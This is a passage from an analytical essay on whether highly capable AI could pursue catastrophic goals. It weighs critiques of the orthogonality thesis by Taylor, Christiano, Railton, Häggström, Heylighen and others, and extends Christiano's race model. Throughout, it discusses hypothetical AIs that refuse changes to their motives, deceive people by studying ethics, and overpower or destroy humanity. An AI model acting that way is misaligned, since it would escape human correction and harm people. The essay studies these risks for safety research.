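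Taylor's model of an agent that thinks under such limits is logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which more and more computer programs bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their prices can settle at different levels in different markets, however long the markets run. But those prices still move as the programs discover connections between statements. Taylor sees no clean way to divide this system into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed, and suspects that advanced minds will be similar.

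An engineer could try to avoid the problem by storing a fixed rule for counting paperclips outside the market. Taylor expects such simple separations to fail in powerful systems, because a process inside the system may become clever enough to pursue its own goals. That failure to build the intended agent wouldn't prove that a better engineer couldn't build it.

Taylor's other main argument concerns changes in what an agent thinks exists. We might define a paperclip as a piece of bent wire that holds sheets of paper together. One commenter on Arbital asks whether a paperclip maximiser might reinterpret that definition once it learned that static electricity can hold paper too. With better physics, the agent would think of the wire as a lattice of atoms and the atoms as disturbances in quantum fields, and the equations for those fields contain no term for paperclips. It would have to translate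 its goal into its new concepts. Several translations might classify every paperclip in a stationery cupboard the same way but differ on whether a bent chain of ten atoms counts.

Taylor thinks the category of paperclips is most natural to minds at roughly our level, and doubts there is a satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts. Taylor compares the problem to having an old map of a house that turns out to have extra rooms, connected in unexpected ways. You can stretch the map until it fits, but the layout of the house doesn't determine where to stretch it.

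Yudkowsky can't dismiss this as a problem about the goal's tractability, because under his definition, special difficulty in remaining a paperclip maximiser is evidence against the thesis. If every agent stopped wanting paperclips once it understood enough physics, no paperclip maximiser could become more capable than that. But Taylor's argument shows only that the goal might be reinterpreted, and a strange interpretation need not make an agent weaker. For example, an AI that decided to cover the planet with bent chains of ten atoms would be no safer than one that covered it with ordinary paperclips.

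Human-friendly goals could also be harder to preserve when an agent's concepts change. "Person", "alive" and "free" are human-scale concepts too, and people already disagree about their boundaries much more than about those of "paperclip". A goal about energy, computing power or a number in the agent's own memory would probably be easier to carry over. Taylor doesn't claim that any of this makes superintelligent AI good.

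### Costs inside a large system

In comments on Arbital, Christiano suggests more specific ways that efficient agents might favour certain goals. They concern how a large system would keep all its parts working toward the same end.

A company's accountant can do much the same work whether the company exists to make money or save whales. But the head of research, who decides which surprising results to follow up, has to know the company's purpose. If orthogonality holds in its most literal form, almost all of a huge AI can be like the accountant, doing vast computations that have little to do with the AI's goal. Christiano thinks this may be impossible. At some level of organisation, a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals, because no generic behaviour can be redirected to an arbitrary goal afterwards.

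Complex goals would then add more overhead than simple ones. Christiano imagines a system that devotes one billionth of its storage to its goal. Suppose the goal takes a million bits to describe, and each part of the system can use only a billionth of its own storage for a copy. The smallest part that can hold a copy then has 10^15 bits of storage, or 125 terabytes, and smaller parts have to work without a full description of the goal. If the goal takes only a thousand bits, a part with 125 gigabytes can hold a copy, so the same overhead lets a simple goal guide much smaller parts of the system.

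The system might save space with an indirect description, such as "whatever is written in the envelope over there". This works for goals of any complexity, since the envelope can hold a long document. But Christiano notes that an agent with the simplest possible goal still has an advantage if that goal is shorter than even the indirect description.

An agent may also be at a disadvantage if its goal concerns the outside world rather than its own sense data. An agent that aims for a certain sensor reading can compare each prediction with the reading it gets and learn from the error. One that aims for healthy tomatoes also has to check that the reading reflects the tomatoes and not, say, a bucket over its head. Christiano suggests that optimising sense data may be a core feature of some useful algorithms, and that redirecting them toward things outside the agent may take a constant fraction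 of its resources. Because the fraction is constant, the handicap wouldn't disappear as systems grew.

According to Arbital, AIXItl, the bounded version of Hutter's ideal agent, can pursue only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to a goal like creating massive diamonds. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a counterexample to orthogonality, because the thesis requires only that some design can pursue each goal, not that every design can. This is a good defence of the weak form of the thesis, but the strong form still needs a design that can pursue the diamond goal without special difficulty.

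Christiano's remaining suggestion is about competition inside the agent. A powerful system might contain many processes, some of which happen to be good at spreading themselves. An agent with a definite goal has to work constantly to keep them under control. An agent that just wants more influence might need less effort, because it can let its character drift toward whatever spreads best.

If these disadvantages are real, the goal of making paperclips has only some of them. It is simple to describe, but paperclips are outside the agent, and an agent that wants them has to prevent its internal processes from taking over. Human-friendly goals have the same two problems and are also much more complex. Christiano accordingly wrote that when he imagined orthogonality failing, it seemed much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. An agent that wants to increase its own influence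 would be least affected.

Christiano offered these examples only as possibilities, without measurements, and thought they mattered less than the general point that "we really don't know what's going on here". They make it unreasonable to be certain of the all-goals claim, but they give little reason to believe that catastrophic goals in particular are inefficient.

### Competition between agents

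*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* applies similar reasoning to rivalry between agents. Its author objects only to the expectation that a self-improving AI will stay devoted to a narrow goal it picked up in training, and doesn't deny that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist.

The essay restates the philosopher Nick Land's view. Self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence are usually thought of as means to other ends. Land thinks that under competition they become ends themselves, and that intelligence is the highest of them because it improves all the others. In Taylor's terms this is a diagonal view, but one in which minds converge on pursuing more intelligence rather than on moral goodness.

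A paperclip maximiser in a competitive world has to learn enough science and strategy to win, and keep its idea of a paperclip coherent while its other concepts change. It also has to go on caring about paperclips after it discovers how it came to want them, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. Meanwhile, its rivals may be pursuing power directly. The essay's author thinks the maximiser could manage all this, but might lose to its rivals as a result.

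*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* gives a simpler version of the argument. It argues that an AI that didn't use resources to make useless paperclips would get better at surviving than AIs that did, and would eventually displace them. The post compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilled person can keep the pencil up for a long time, but a slight disturbance will eventually knock it over, and it won't stand up again by itself.

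The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser doesn't have to make any paperclips during the race. It can put all its resources into winning and make paperclips afterwards. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry makes the general argument that an agent can do science "for now" without loving science, as long as it understands at least as well as we do that science will lead to more paperclips later. Anyone who thinks the agent's lack of curiosity would hold it back is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does, but a sufficiently intelligent agent would also know that way and use it. Similarly, getting milk from the fridge because you want to drink it is not much harder than getting it because you love getting milk.

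*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that agents can pursue intelligence and resources as means to other goals, but argues that this doesn't settle which agents will win. Winning also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up when it reflects on them, when its concepts change and when it meets dangers that nobody foresaw. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake might do better in those conditions. For example, it would investigate a strange signal from space without first having to work out how the signal could lead to more paperclips.

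This would be an advantage over a maximiser that funded only research with a foreseeable use. But a clever maximiser would know from the history of science that unplanned discoveries are often useful, and it could fund open-ended research for that reason, as governments do. Nor does it need an exact definition of a paperclip while it is competing with other agents. Wanting to make as many paperclips as possible later, whatever they turn out to be, is reason enough to win now. The answer would be stronger if it identified something useful that an agent valuing intelligence as an end does better than any agent valuing it as a means could.

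Valuing intelligence as an end might also put an agent at a disadvantage. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. If small AI agents could copy themselves using very few resources and steal each other's useful mechanisms, a huge number of them might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That reply works for ants, which evolve slowly, but the commenter was imagining agents that change quickly.

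The essay also uses people as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows, since an ancestral urge to explore the next valley eventually led to maps of the cosmic microwave background. But people started with many different drives, and the author admits that we still care a great deal about food and sex. Learning that a goal was an accident of training also probably wouldn't make an AI give it up. Parents can know that their love for their children evolved because it helped spread genes, and still love them.

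The objection the author calls "the real crux" is that an AI with a stupid goal might win once, early on, and then prevent rivals from appearing. The author answers that staying in control would still be very hard, because the AI would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict. That gives the AI a good reason to remain intelligent, but it could do so in order to keep making paperclips.

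The author says that the view would lose support if increasingly capable models kept their literal training goals as their concepts changed, or if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid goals in complex environments. The opposite results would suggest that many goals are a disadvantage, not only maximising paperclips. An agent that spent resources on human welfare while competing would also have fewer left for the competition. If it could avoid this by waiting until it had won, so could a paperclip maximiser.

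### Why kind goals and not paperclips?

People who expect capable AI to be benevolent need to show that some handicap would limit an AI pursuing paperclips but not one pursuing kindness. Yudkowsky argues that the burden is on them to identify this handicap, since an ideal agent can pursue either goal.

Arbital supports this with research on tiling agents, which are meant to be able to build successors with the same goals. By early 2017, researchers had designed tiling agents that could reason about themselves and keep their goals stable. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If it were exactly 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size n, a statement of size 5 would take about four billion steps and one of size 10 would take around 10^308. These agents are far too slow to be practical, but their computing time is finite and the designer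 can still choose any utility function. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks designers lose this choice in practical agents may have to keep narrowing that claim as researchers find more efficient designs.

The proposals from Millidge, Taylor, Christiano and followers of Land don't meet this challenge. Where they give a reason why some goals would be easier to give a capable AI than others, the easier goals are things like sensory rewards and influence, and kindness has no obvious advantage over making paperclips.

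Yudkowsky's reply doesn't establish the all-goals claim, though. The goal has remained a free choice through some progress from impossible designs to slightly less impossible ones, but these are still very far from anything that could run. Today's capable systems came from training rather than from scaling down an ideal agent. Someone who is confident that efficient agents exist for every tractable goal also has a burden of proof. Christiano called 99% confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy" if it is a claim about efficiency, though Yudkowsky replied that he had not chosen the number lightly.

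According to Dung, a critic has to show that certain final goals are a precondition for having, or learning, certain problem-solving abilities. Reinforcement learning works with many different rewards, which is some evidence against this, but Dung leaves open whether as many different rewards would work for teaching a superintelligence's range of abilities. If not, developers would have fewer rewards to choose from, which would indirectly limit the goals the system could have. Dung adds that it isn't clear how far the evidence extends to other kinds of training, partly because it is harder to say what final goal the resulting system would have.

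Learning an ability could require different goals from having it. Suppose a new agent gets a reward only when it makes a paperclip, and its random movements produce one in every trillion attempts. It will learn almost nothing. An agent rewarded for predicting its surroundings gets feedback constantly, and might eventually understand wire, machines and factories. If its developers can then give it the goal of making paperclips with little effort, the difficulty of learning from paperclip rewards doesn't rule out a capable paperclip maximiser.

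But if much of the agent's competence consists of stored behaviour that suits the old reward, the developers may have to retrain much of it using a reward that is still too rare to be of much help. In that case, the difficulty of switching goals at runtime would also limit which agents people could design. This is probably the critics' best case, because it explains how training could produce very capable agents with some goals and only mediocre ones with others. The argument depends on which rewards can be used to train general competence. A good candidate would give frequent feedback on many kinds of task, which a company's profit could do but the number of paperclips in the world may not.

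## The view that competence brings human-like goals

Many people expect more intelligent machines to behave better, which Myers and Everett describe in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* as an unspoken assumption about AI. If it were true, high competence would come with good goals, which is much more hopeful than the links between competence and goals that Christiano and Taylor describe. But people who assume this tend to conflate three claims: that a highly capable AI will understand morality, that it will be motivated to act morally, and that it will have the ordinary mix of human motives.

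Suppose an AI manages a nursing home and could save money by sedating the residents. If it understands morality, it can explain why this would be wrong. If it is motivated by morality, it won't sedate them. If it has the usual mix of human motives, it is much like a human manager, who cares about the residents but also about the budget, a promotion and getting home on time.

An argument for any of these claims could show that a highly capable AI with a catastrophic goal is impossible, that it would be inefficient, or only that developers are less likely to produce one. Impossibility would refute the some-goals claim. Inefficiency would refute it only if every goal that is both catastrophic and tractable fell below the threshold τ. A lower likelihood would weaken support only for the likely-goals claim.

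### Understanding morality

The claim about understanding is easy to defend. Dung writes that, other things being equal, we should expect a smarter person to be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. Thorstad, citing Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, notes that language models already show a good deal of moral understanding. The claim is close to true by definition for a superintelligence, which would outperform people at virtually everything.

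Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept all of this. Dung allows that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers while caring only about paperclips. It would have a reason to study ethics, because knowing what people find shocking would help it deceive them. So understanding alone doesn't rule out any goals.

Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings good motives, because the Nazis persecuted many of those scientists, giving them reasons to object that had nothing to do with intelligence. Exceptions such as Heisenberg are also enough for the some-goals claim.

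### A shared root for moral and general learning

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a better reason to think that understanding and motivation develop together. If engineers added morality to a finished intelligence as a separate part, someone could remove it without damaging anything else. But Railton explores the possibility that moral learning and general learning have a common basis, in which case an AI's sensitivity to moral considerations would be "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its ability to solve problems.

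The argument starts with infants, who learn by forming expectations and correcting them when they fail. The most important things they have to predict are the people around them. By about nine months, infants can work out what someone is trying to do. Later they learn that other people may want and believe different things than they do. Moral judgement needs this ability too, since it is hard to know whether you are hurting someone if you can see the situation only from your own side.

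A baby also has to trust before she has evidence. If she refused to rely on her eyes and ears until she had checked them, she would never learn anything, because she would need them to do the checking. If she trusted nobody until they had proved reliable, she would miss the experiences that could show her whom to trust. Railton therefore counts a readiness to cooperate as a basic faculty of learning, like perception or memory. Toddlers in their second year will try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures question adults' rules that seem harmful or unfair.

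Cooperation also explains much of our intelligence as a species. A two-year-old child working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But children that age spontaneously join in shared tasks and divide the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Railton thinks that language, culture and most of our later advantage grew from this cooperation.

Informal polls of Railton's students suggest that adults use general knowledge about people to make moral judgements. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a large man across the track, who will step in front of it and stop it with his body. Between 60% and 70% of the students say you shouldn't beckon. In another case, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth man will follow the same gesture onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. One person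 dies and five survive in both cases, but most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning, while waving would make no difference. Railton suggests that we judge an action partly by imagining what kind of person would do it.

Railton also cites research finding that psychopaths, despite their reputation as cold masterminds, have serious problems paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

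All this is decent evidence that predicting people and judging them morally depend on the same abilities. It is weaker evidence that an agent with those abilities has to care about anyone. Suppose the AI in the nursing home gives each plan the score

money saved − w × predicted harm to the residents,

where w is how much it cares about the residents. Sedating them would save $10,000, and the AI predicts 500 units of harm. If w is 0, the score is 10,000 and the AI goes ahead. If w is 100, the score is −40,000 and it refuses. The AI's prediction of harm is equally good in both cases. Railton could reply that an AI with w = 0 would never have learned to predict harm so well, because it would have had no reason to pay attention to it. But any agent whose plans depend on people has a reason to pay attention to them, whether or not it cares how they feel.

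The research on psychopaths doesn't settle whether good planning requires kindness, because a disorder that damages attention and self-control could make someone both plan worse and treat others worse. Railton also accepts that people with Machiavellian personalities can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others. But exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one, and no known human community consists mainly of such people. Self-driving cars would likewise learn to drive safely much sooner if they shared their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage over the rest.

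This is a good argument that AIs would benefit from cooperating with each other, but not that they would have to cooperate with us. The cars could share all their data and still drive with no regard for cyclists' safety. Copies of a single AI might find it especially easy to trust each other and nobody else. Railton mentions a parallel in children, who come to favour people they see as members of their own group.

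Railton speculates that people would be "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", and that superintelligent machines should be able to see this, especially if they have developed as our partners. But this gives an AI a reason to treat us well only as long as we have something to contribute. We might soon have nothing to contribute to a system that outperformed every human organisation at virtually everything.

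Dung points out that Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Kiener's *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, which summarizes later lectures, describes Railton's main concern as the partially intelligent systems we already have. If Railton is right, developers are less likely to build a highly capable AI with no moral sensitivity, and such an AI might also be less capable than it could have been. The evidence from infants and psychopaths doesn't show how much less capable.

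### Whether a general intelligence would reconsider its goals

An AI that learned a bad goal might still come to reject it. Müller and Cannon (2021) draw on this possibility in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* to object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. But Müller and Cannon think that escaping human control would take general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the army should lose one battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may care more that they both enjoy the game than about winning.

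They then imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual stories about AI risk, such a system can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But in these stories it never concludes that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary and ask why an AI that can realise so much would not realise these things too.

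Häggström replies by distinguishing between considering an idea and accepting it. A superintelligence can consider any idea that we can, but its greater intelligence may make it less likely to accept some of them, such as the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is false, and the AI will reject it. If it means less pleasure or more suffering in the world, the AI may well agree with the claim, but that doesn't give it a reason to care. The line between the thought about being turned off and the thought about suffering therefore isn't arbitrary, because only the first affects the AI's chances of winning.

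Häggström applies the same reasoning to an AI that reconsiders its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will normally keep its goal. Häggström concludes that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and might sometimes do so, but would rarely change them outside special situations, such as a threat from a stronger AI.

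The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not simply maximising paperclips. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like maximising paperclips, which is part of what the critics doubt.

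Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Dung offers two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that people may be no different from AI in this respect, because our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't give up after thinking about them. This doesn't help much, because hunger strikers put other goals ahead of food, and the reply doesn't explain where those goals come from. The second is that AI may differ from people, because training may set an AI's final goals independently of its reasoning. This is more plausible, at least for systems that developers train with rewards.

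Even if every general intelligence reconsidered its goals, it wouldn't necessarily choose goals that were safe for us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate that view and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. To refute the some-goals claim, they would have to show that reflection would lead every highly capable agent away from catastrophic goals, not just that agents can reflect.

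Müller and Cannon also discuss ways to rescue the argument they criticise. A defender could say that any goal is as good as any other, so the AI would have nothing to discover by reflecting, but they object that nobody has defended this assumption. Or a defender could say that an AI might know what is right without being motivated to do it. They think this would need a defence too, but observe that anyone who assumes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. The catastrophic-risk argument would then need only the claim that morality might not motivate a superintelligence, which is much narrower than the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

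### Moral truths that motivate

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can know what is right and be unmoved by it. Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone without a desire, whereas Kant thought that more rational beings would have both better moral insight and better motivation. Häggström used the second view to challenge the orthogonality thesis in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and Dung sets out the resulting argument as follows:

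1. There are objective moral truths. (This is moral realism.)
2. We can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. (This is a strong form of moral internalism.)
4. So a superintelligence would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

The premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, 65% of philosophers specialising in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung expects moral realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism.

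Many internalists accept only a weaker version of the third premise. They may hold that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can outweigh moral ones. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, or it might have a faint wish to spare us and a much stronger wish to make paperclips. Dung grants the strong version anyway, to give the argument its best chance.

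A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give wise advice, but have no desire to do what is right. According to Dung, strong internalists usually accept that someone like this could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. Dung says this reply is "not comforting" when applied to a superintelligence, because if one said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement.

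An AI that can't make sincere moral judgements could still predict what people would call wrong, design weapons and outwit governments, which is all the intelligence it needs to overpower us. This holds even if, as a moral realist might object, the AI lacks some moral knowledge and so isn't really superintelligent. Internalists say its judgements don't count as moral because it lacks the right motive, not because it reasons badly.

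Häggström takes the argument from moral realism more seriously. He uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that morality is objective, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to act on it (a form of internalism). He accepts that if all three parts are true, his reasoning about the paperclip maximiser fails, because the AI would abandon paperclips once it understood morality, but he is sceptical that they are. If sound, this argument would make an immoral superintelligence impossible, whereas Railton's would make one unlikely or less capable.

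A perfectly moral superintelligence might still kill us. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom considered what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would use our matter too. Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way for us and giving up the other hundred billion galaxies. The argument therefore refutes the some-goals claim only if the true morality would have a superintelligence leave us alive and in control of our future.

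### Motives from evolution

An AI with the motives of an ordinary person would still be very different from a paperclip maximiser. One reason to expect a capable AI to have such motives is that ours developed together with our intelligence. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen traces values back to the need of living things to keep themselves going. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food. An animal spits out a bitter berry, which protects it from poison without its having to be poisoned first. Evolution gradually added many more of these safeguards, including pain, fear, attachment and curiosity. It also shaped the senses to notice what mattered to the animal, so no animal developed a neutral intelligence first and acquired a goal for it later.

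Heylighen doesn't think this account applies to AI, though it is plausible for animals. People select AI systems for being useful, not for surviving on their own. A language model doesn't have to look for food or repair itself, and if the power fails, it stops. Heylighen concludes that AI has acquired preferences but no inherent values, and no drive to dominate anyone. So the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect the ordinary mix of human motives in a language model. It might give a reason to expect some of them in AIs that had to compete for survival over many generations, but self-preservation would be a more obvious candidate than kindness.

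### Motives from human text

Heylighen argues separately that language models learn human values from what people write. A model can't compare every possible answer, so it builds one by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word. It bases these choices on patterns in the text it learned from, and those patterns reflect what the writers valued as well as what they knew.

If someone gives a model the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will probably continue with something like "morally wrong", and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen argues that, similarly, a brilliant model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production wouldn't suggest using people as raw material. Even if it knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, the idea would be too far from anything a human engineer would propose. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality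 thesis doesn't apply to a model, because it gets its knowledge and its values from the same texts in the same way.

Unlike the arguments from infancy and metaethics, a stronger argument for human-like motives starts from how companies build their most capable systems. It is easier to predict the next line of a love letter, a resignation speech or a ransom note if you can tell what the writer wants, so a model that predicts all of them well has probably learned something about nearly every common human motive. Developers who turn the model into an agent can draw on those motives with little further training, but they would have to build a single-minded devotion to paperclips almost from scratch.

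But a model can predict a motive without having it. To continue a crime novel, it has to predict what the murderer will do as well as what the detective will do. Heylighen thinks the training texts are very unlikely to contain criminal plans, because writers usually propose things their readers will find acceptable. But novels, histories and court records contain many criminal plans, and a model that had learned nothing from them would be bad at predicting text. Heylighen also accepts that a model's answers may seem to reflect different values depending on the prompt. That makes it harder to say which, if any, of the motives it can imitate is its own.

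The claim that models absorb our values is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they have no desire for power. People write about ambition at least as much as about compassion. Heylighen attributes the human desire for power to natural selection, which language models never went through, but compassion is also a product of natural selection. If text can pass on compassion, it should be able to pass on the desire for power too. Developers might prevent this by rewarding models for being helpful and discouraging them from being domineering, and Heylighen says that training on people's feedback makes models conform to their users' values. But then the good motives come from the developers' choices about what to reward, and a developer who rewarded something else could get an equally competent model with worse motives.

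Heylighen puts the probability that a model would suggest making paperclips out of people at zero. This is too strong, because models choose their words partly at random and the texts they learn from include many discussions of AIs that turn people into paperclips, an exception that Heylighen acknowledges. Heylighen also considers a misguided company that forces a model to maximise a single thing, and expects the result to be less creative and adaptable, and therefore less intelligent. That prediction relies on the earlier argument that an agent needs many values to direct its attention, and the success of chess programs is evidence against it.

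Learning from human text therefore makes some catastrophic goals less likely but not impossible, and the case that it makes them inefficient is weak. The argument from human text also mainly concerns the motives a model starts with. Companies then train their models to complete long tasks, and the more of a model's competence comes from this later training, the less we can infer about its goals from its origins in human writing.

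## How large an efficiency loss a catastrophic goal can carry

An agent that wants paperclips or profit might still be far more capable than we are, even if the critics are right that it would be more capable with some other goal. Whether the loss of capability would protect us depends on how large it is and on whom the agent has to beat.

### What is left of the realizability challenge

Armstrong calls the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by people could have "Incompleteness", and accepts that it would contradict the orthogonality thesis. But the goals in those categories might all be harmless, such as composing limericks.

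The challenge now rests on the claim that every tractable and catastrophic goal keeps an agent below τ, the relative efficiency it needs to overpower humanity. This is true only if even the goal with the smallest efficiency loss keeps an agent below τ. Suppose τ is 0.6, and relative efficiency is 0.3 for making paperclips, 0.7 for seeking profit and 0.95 for seeking influence. The paperclip maximiser then couldn't overpower humanity, but the agents seeking profit and influence could.

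In his version of the challenge, Christiano mostly admits ignorance, and it matters whether we are ignorant about each goal for the same reason. Suppose profit, reward and influence each have a 30% chance of falling below the threshold. The probability that all three do is 2.7% (0.3³) if the chances are independent, but 30% if a single obstacle would handicap all of them or none. So the critic should look for an obstacle that all catastrophic goals share. The obstacles Christiano suggested, such as the extra work of pursuing something outside the agent's own senses, would hardly affect an agent that pursues only influence.

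Armstrong has an argument that might show the efficiency loss is limited for any goal. It starts with an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone followed a given policy. The Oracle is connected to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The second AI queries the Oracle about each of its options and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips, so the pair amounts to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to say that nobody could build such an Oracle, or that it would stop working when connected to the wrong AI.

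The pair could be slow, though, because the second AI might have to ask about a thousand plans to find a good one when an agent with better instincts would consider only ten. The second AI could avoid this by asking the Oracle to find the best plan for making paperclips. But an Oracle that finds good plans for any goal as efficiently as any other agent is very close to what the critic says might not exist. So although the argument is good evidence that strange goals can go with great ability, it gives little reason to think the efficiency loss is small.

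### The 95% standard and the 50% standard

Readers of the orthogonality entry on Arbital could vote on how likely the thesis was to be true, and Christiano was surprised to see votes of 99%. But a paperclip maximiser that remained at 95% efficiency forever would satisfy Yudkowsky's standard and fail Christiano's, which requires the figure to approach 100%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be about 100% as technologically sophisticated as other agents. (An agent that thinks slightly less efficiently can still end up with the same rockets and factories.)

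Christiano then considered a much lower standard, 50% efficiency. He would call orthogonality "very likely" at that level, but thought 99% confidence was far too high. He wouldn't have been especially confident even if he had been unable to think of any plausible counterexamples. He wouldn't have given 99% even to the weaker thesis that ignores efficiency.

This is a sensible objection to near-certainty about all tractable goals, but it is weaker against the some-goals claim, which requires only one catastrophic goal to reach τ.

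Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the loss to be small in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. A paperclip maximiser that expands into space has a long chain of goals. It explores to control matter, builds probes to explore, collects materials to build a probe, lays rails for a cart of titanium to collect the materials, and moves a lever upward to lay the rails. Each step must not undermine the goals above it. An agent that wanted only to hoard resources would need nearly the same chain, and nearly all the thinking would go into designing probes and factories. An agent that couldn't coordinate its plans like this couldn't win a game of Go or even cross a room without tangling its limbs.

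If the chain had 25 levels and each took equal effort to check, adding a paperclip goal at the top would increase the checking by 4%. Yudkowsky expects an even smaller increase, because whoever lays the rails can usually ignore what the titanium is for. This argument is persuasive for an agent that plans explicitly, but less so for one that relies on stored habits, since a different goal at the top might have required different habits at every level below it.

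### A race between two projects

Christiano used what he called a simple toy model to convert these percentages into chances of winning. He was estimating how much a handicap would reduce a human-friendly project's chances, but the same arithmetic applies to a dangerous project.

In Christiano's model, two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity depends heavily on luck. It follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects land between half and twice the typical productivity. One project's typical productivity is 5% lower than its rival's.

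1. On the logarithmic scale, the handicap is ln 0.95 = −0.051.
2. The luck of each project has a standard deviation of ln 2 = 0.693. The difference between two independent projects has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693 = 0.980.
3. The handicapped project therefore starts 0.051 / 0.980 = 0.052 standard deviations behind. A bell curve gives it a 48% chance of finishing ahead.

The handicap costs only two percentage points because luck is so much larger. Christiano added that the disadvantage grows over a longer time if the luck averages out. Suppose the race lasts for n periods with fresh luck in each, and the project with the higher average log-productivity wins. The typical size of the luck shrinks by a factor of √n, while the handicap h stays the same:

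chance of winning = Φ( √n × ln(1 − h) / (√2 × ln 2) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Handicap | One period | 10 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 43% | 30% |
| 10% | 46% | 37% | 14% |
| 50% | 24% | 1.3% | less than one in a trillion |
| 90% | 1% | less than one in a trillion | effectively zero |

Christiano gave only the 48% figure. The formula and the other entries are calculations that extend his model, as are the variations below.

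If a catastrophic goal halved an agent's productivity, the agent would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of winning in a single period. If the goal cut productivity by 90%, the agent would be fairly safe to ignore, unless there were many like it. Over 100 periods, even a 10% cut would be a serious handicap.

The results also depend on how much luck varies. If the standard deviation of luck were a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, a project with a 5% handicap would win a single period only 35% of the time. Nobody has measured the size of this luck factor for a race to build superintelligence, and Christiano said he hadn't thought much about the question quantitatively.

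A handicap reduces a project's chance of winning by a larger proportion when there are more competitors, as Christiano also noted. If one of ten projects has a 5% handicap, its chance falls from 10% to about 8.9%, a relative loss of 11%. In a race between two projects, the relative loss is about 4%.

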